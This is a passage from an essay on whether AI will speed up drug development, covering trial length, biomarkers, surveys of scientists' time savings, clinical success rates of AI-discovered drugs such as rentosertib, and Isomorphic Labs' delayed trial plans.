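Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, accepts that trials need reform but doubts that better drugs would make them fast. Researchers who want to know whether a treatment keeps cancer away for five years have to wait five years, even if the drug is more likely to work.

Amodei's point about large effects answers part of this. If half the untreated patients relapse within a year and almost none of the treated patients do, a regulator can approve the drug long before year five. But nobody would yet know how long the benefit lasts or whether harm would appear later, as leukaemia did in the Paris gene therapy trial.

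Both Teslo and Amodei want more trials to rely on biomarkers, which are measurements, such as a protein level, that change before a patient's health does. Biomarkers can shorten trials by years, but some don't reliably predict whether a drug will help patients. The FDA approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's because it cleared amyloid from the brain, although there wasn't good evidence that it slowed patients' decline. AI could help find better biomarkers, but it would need data from trials that run at today's pace.

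Prevention takes the longest. The cardiologist Eric Topol, who has written widely about AI in medicine, stresses that cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's develop over about two decades, which gives doctors time to identify people at risk and intervene. It is reasonable to hope that AI will help them do this, even without a new drug. But the results of prevention trials would probably come after the executives' deadlines.

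### Where scientists' time goes now

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by Google and MIT researchers of 637 British and American scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. A week's work that used to take 45 hours would now take 38, which is about 1.2 times as fast. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

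In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall quotes Codreanu as saying that 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. Checking is especially slow in biology, where a scientist has to make a predicted protein and test it in a living system.

The figures are rough. The researchers recruited scientists through online panels, so heavy users of AI may be overrepresented. People are also poor judges of how much time AI saves them, as METR's experiment with programmers showed, and the survey covers many fields besides medicine. Still, based on the partial speed-up calculation, we would expect a growing backlog if AI made ideas much easier to generate and left experiments unchanged.

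AI companies' own studies are more hopeful about the future. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyzed 207,000 research sessions. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), it estimates that AI could eventually multiply scientific output by up to 16. It puts the gain from current systems at about twofold in computational fields and finds that laboratory work limits biology and chemistry. Liao, Shan and Chatterji's *Science at the Frontier* (2026), an OpenAI study, found that 98% of surveyed scientists expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. These scientists had all enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so the sample mostly left out doubters.

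### AI-designed drugs so far

AI already does well at some early steps. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* describes an August 2026 test in which Claude designed proteins to bind to 15 targets and succeeded for 14. Such work used to take a specialist weeks or months per target. Hassabis's forecast of design in weeks may therefore come true for some kinds of drug, although a protein that binds to its target is still a long way from being a medicine.

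Evidence from patients is much more limited. Bilodeau (2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*) writes that few AI drugs have reached trials, and that those tend to do better than other drugs in phase 1 but may not keep that advantage. In 2024, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that 21 of the 24 AI-discovered drugs that had finished phase 1 succeeded (88%), compared with the usual 52%. In phase 2, four of ten succeeded (40%), compared with the usual 29%.

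The phase 1 result is too good to be luck, though it may be inflated if companies that depend on one AI drug are slower to abandon it. The phase 2 result could easily be luck, since at least four of ten AI drugs would pass about a third of the time even if they were no better than others at that stage. With the better pass rate in phase 1 and ordinary rates afterwards, the likelihood of approval would rise from 8% to about 13%, a useful gain but smaller than the doubling assumed above.

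The best-known candidate is rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target and to design the molecule. In a trial of 71 patients published in 2025, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. The groups were small, so the true difference could be much smaller. Verge Genomics also used AI to find a drug for the nerve disease ALS, but that drug did not get beyond an early trial.

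According to Transformer, no drug labelled as AI-discovered was on the market as of August 2026. A forecast of the first one needs to define "AI-discovered", because it came true long ago if any use of AI counts, but not yet if AI must choose the target and design the drug. In 2022 the FDA approved baricitinib, an existing arthritis drug, for COVID-19, a use that researchers had found with the help of AI. Moderna also used machine learning in developing a cancer vaccine, but it began that work years before ChatGPT existed.

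Isomorphic Labs offers the clearest test of a dated promise. Hassabis said its drugs would be in clinical trials by the end of 2025, and the company was preparing for trials that July (Nolan, *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs has grand ambitions to 'solve all diseases' with AI*, 2025). In January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026 (Reuters, *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline*, 2026). When the company announced $5 billion of new funding that November, it was still reporting only preclinical results (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). It didn't say which drug it would test first or when (MoveTheNeedle.news, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach*, 2026).

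A delay of a year or so is ordinary in drug development, and this one hasn't put investors off. It also came before clinical trials, which are the slow part. If the company's first trial begins in 2027 and development takes the median ten years, its first drug will reach patients in 2037, about two years after the date by which Hassabis thought disease might end. If the drug works as well as imatinib did, it could arrive by 2030.
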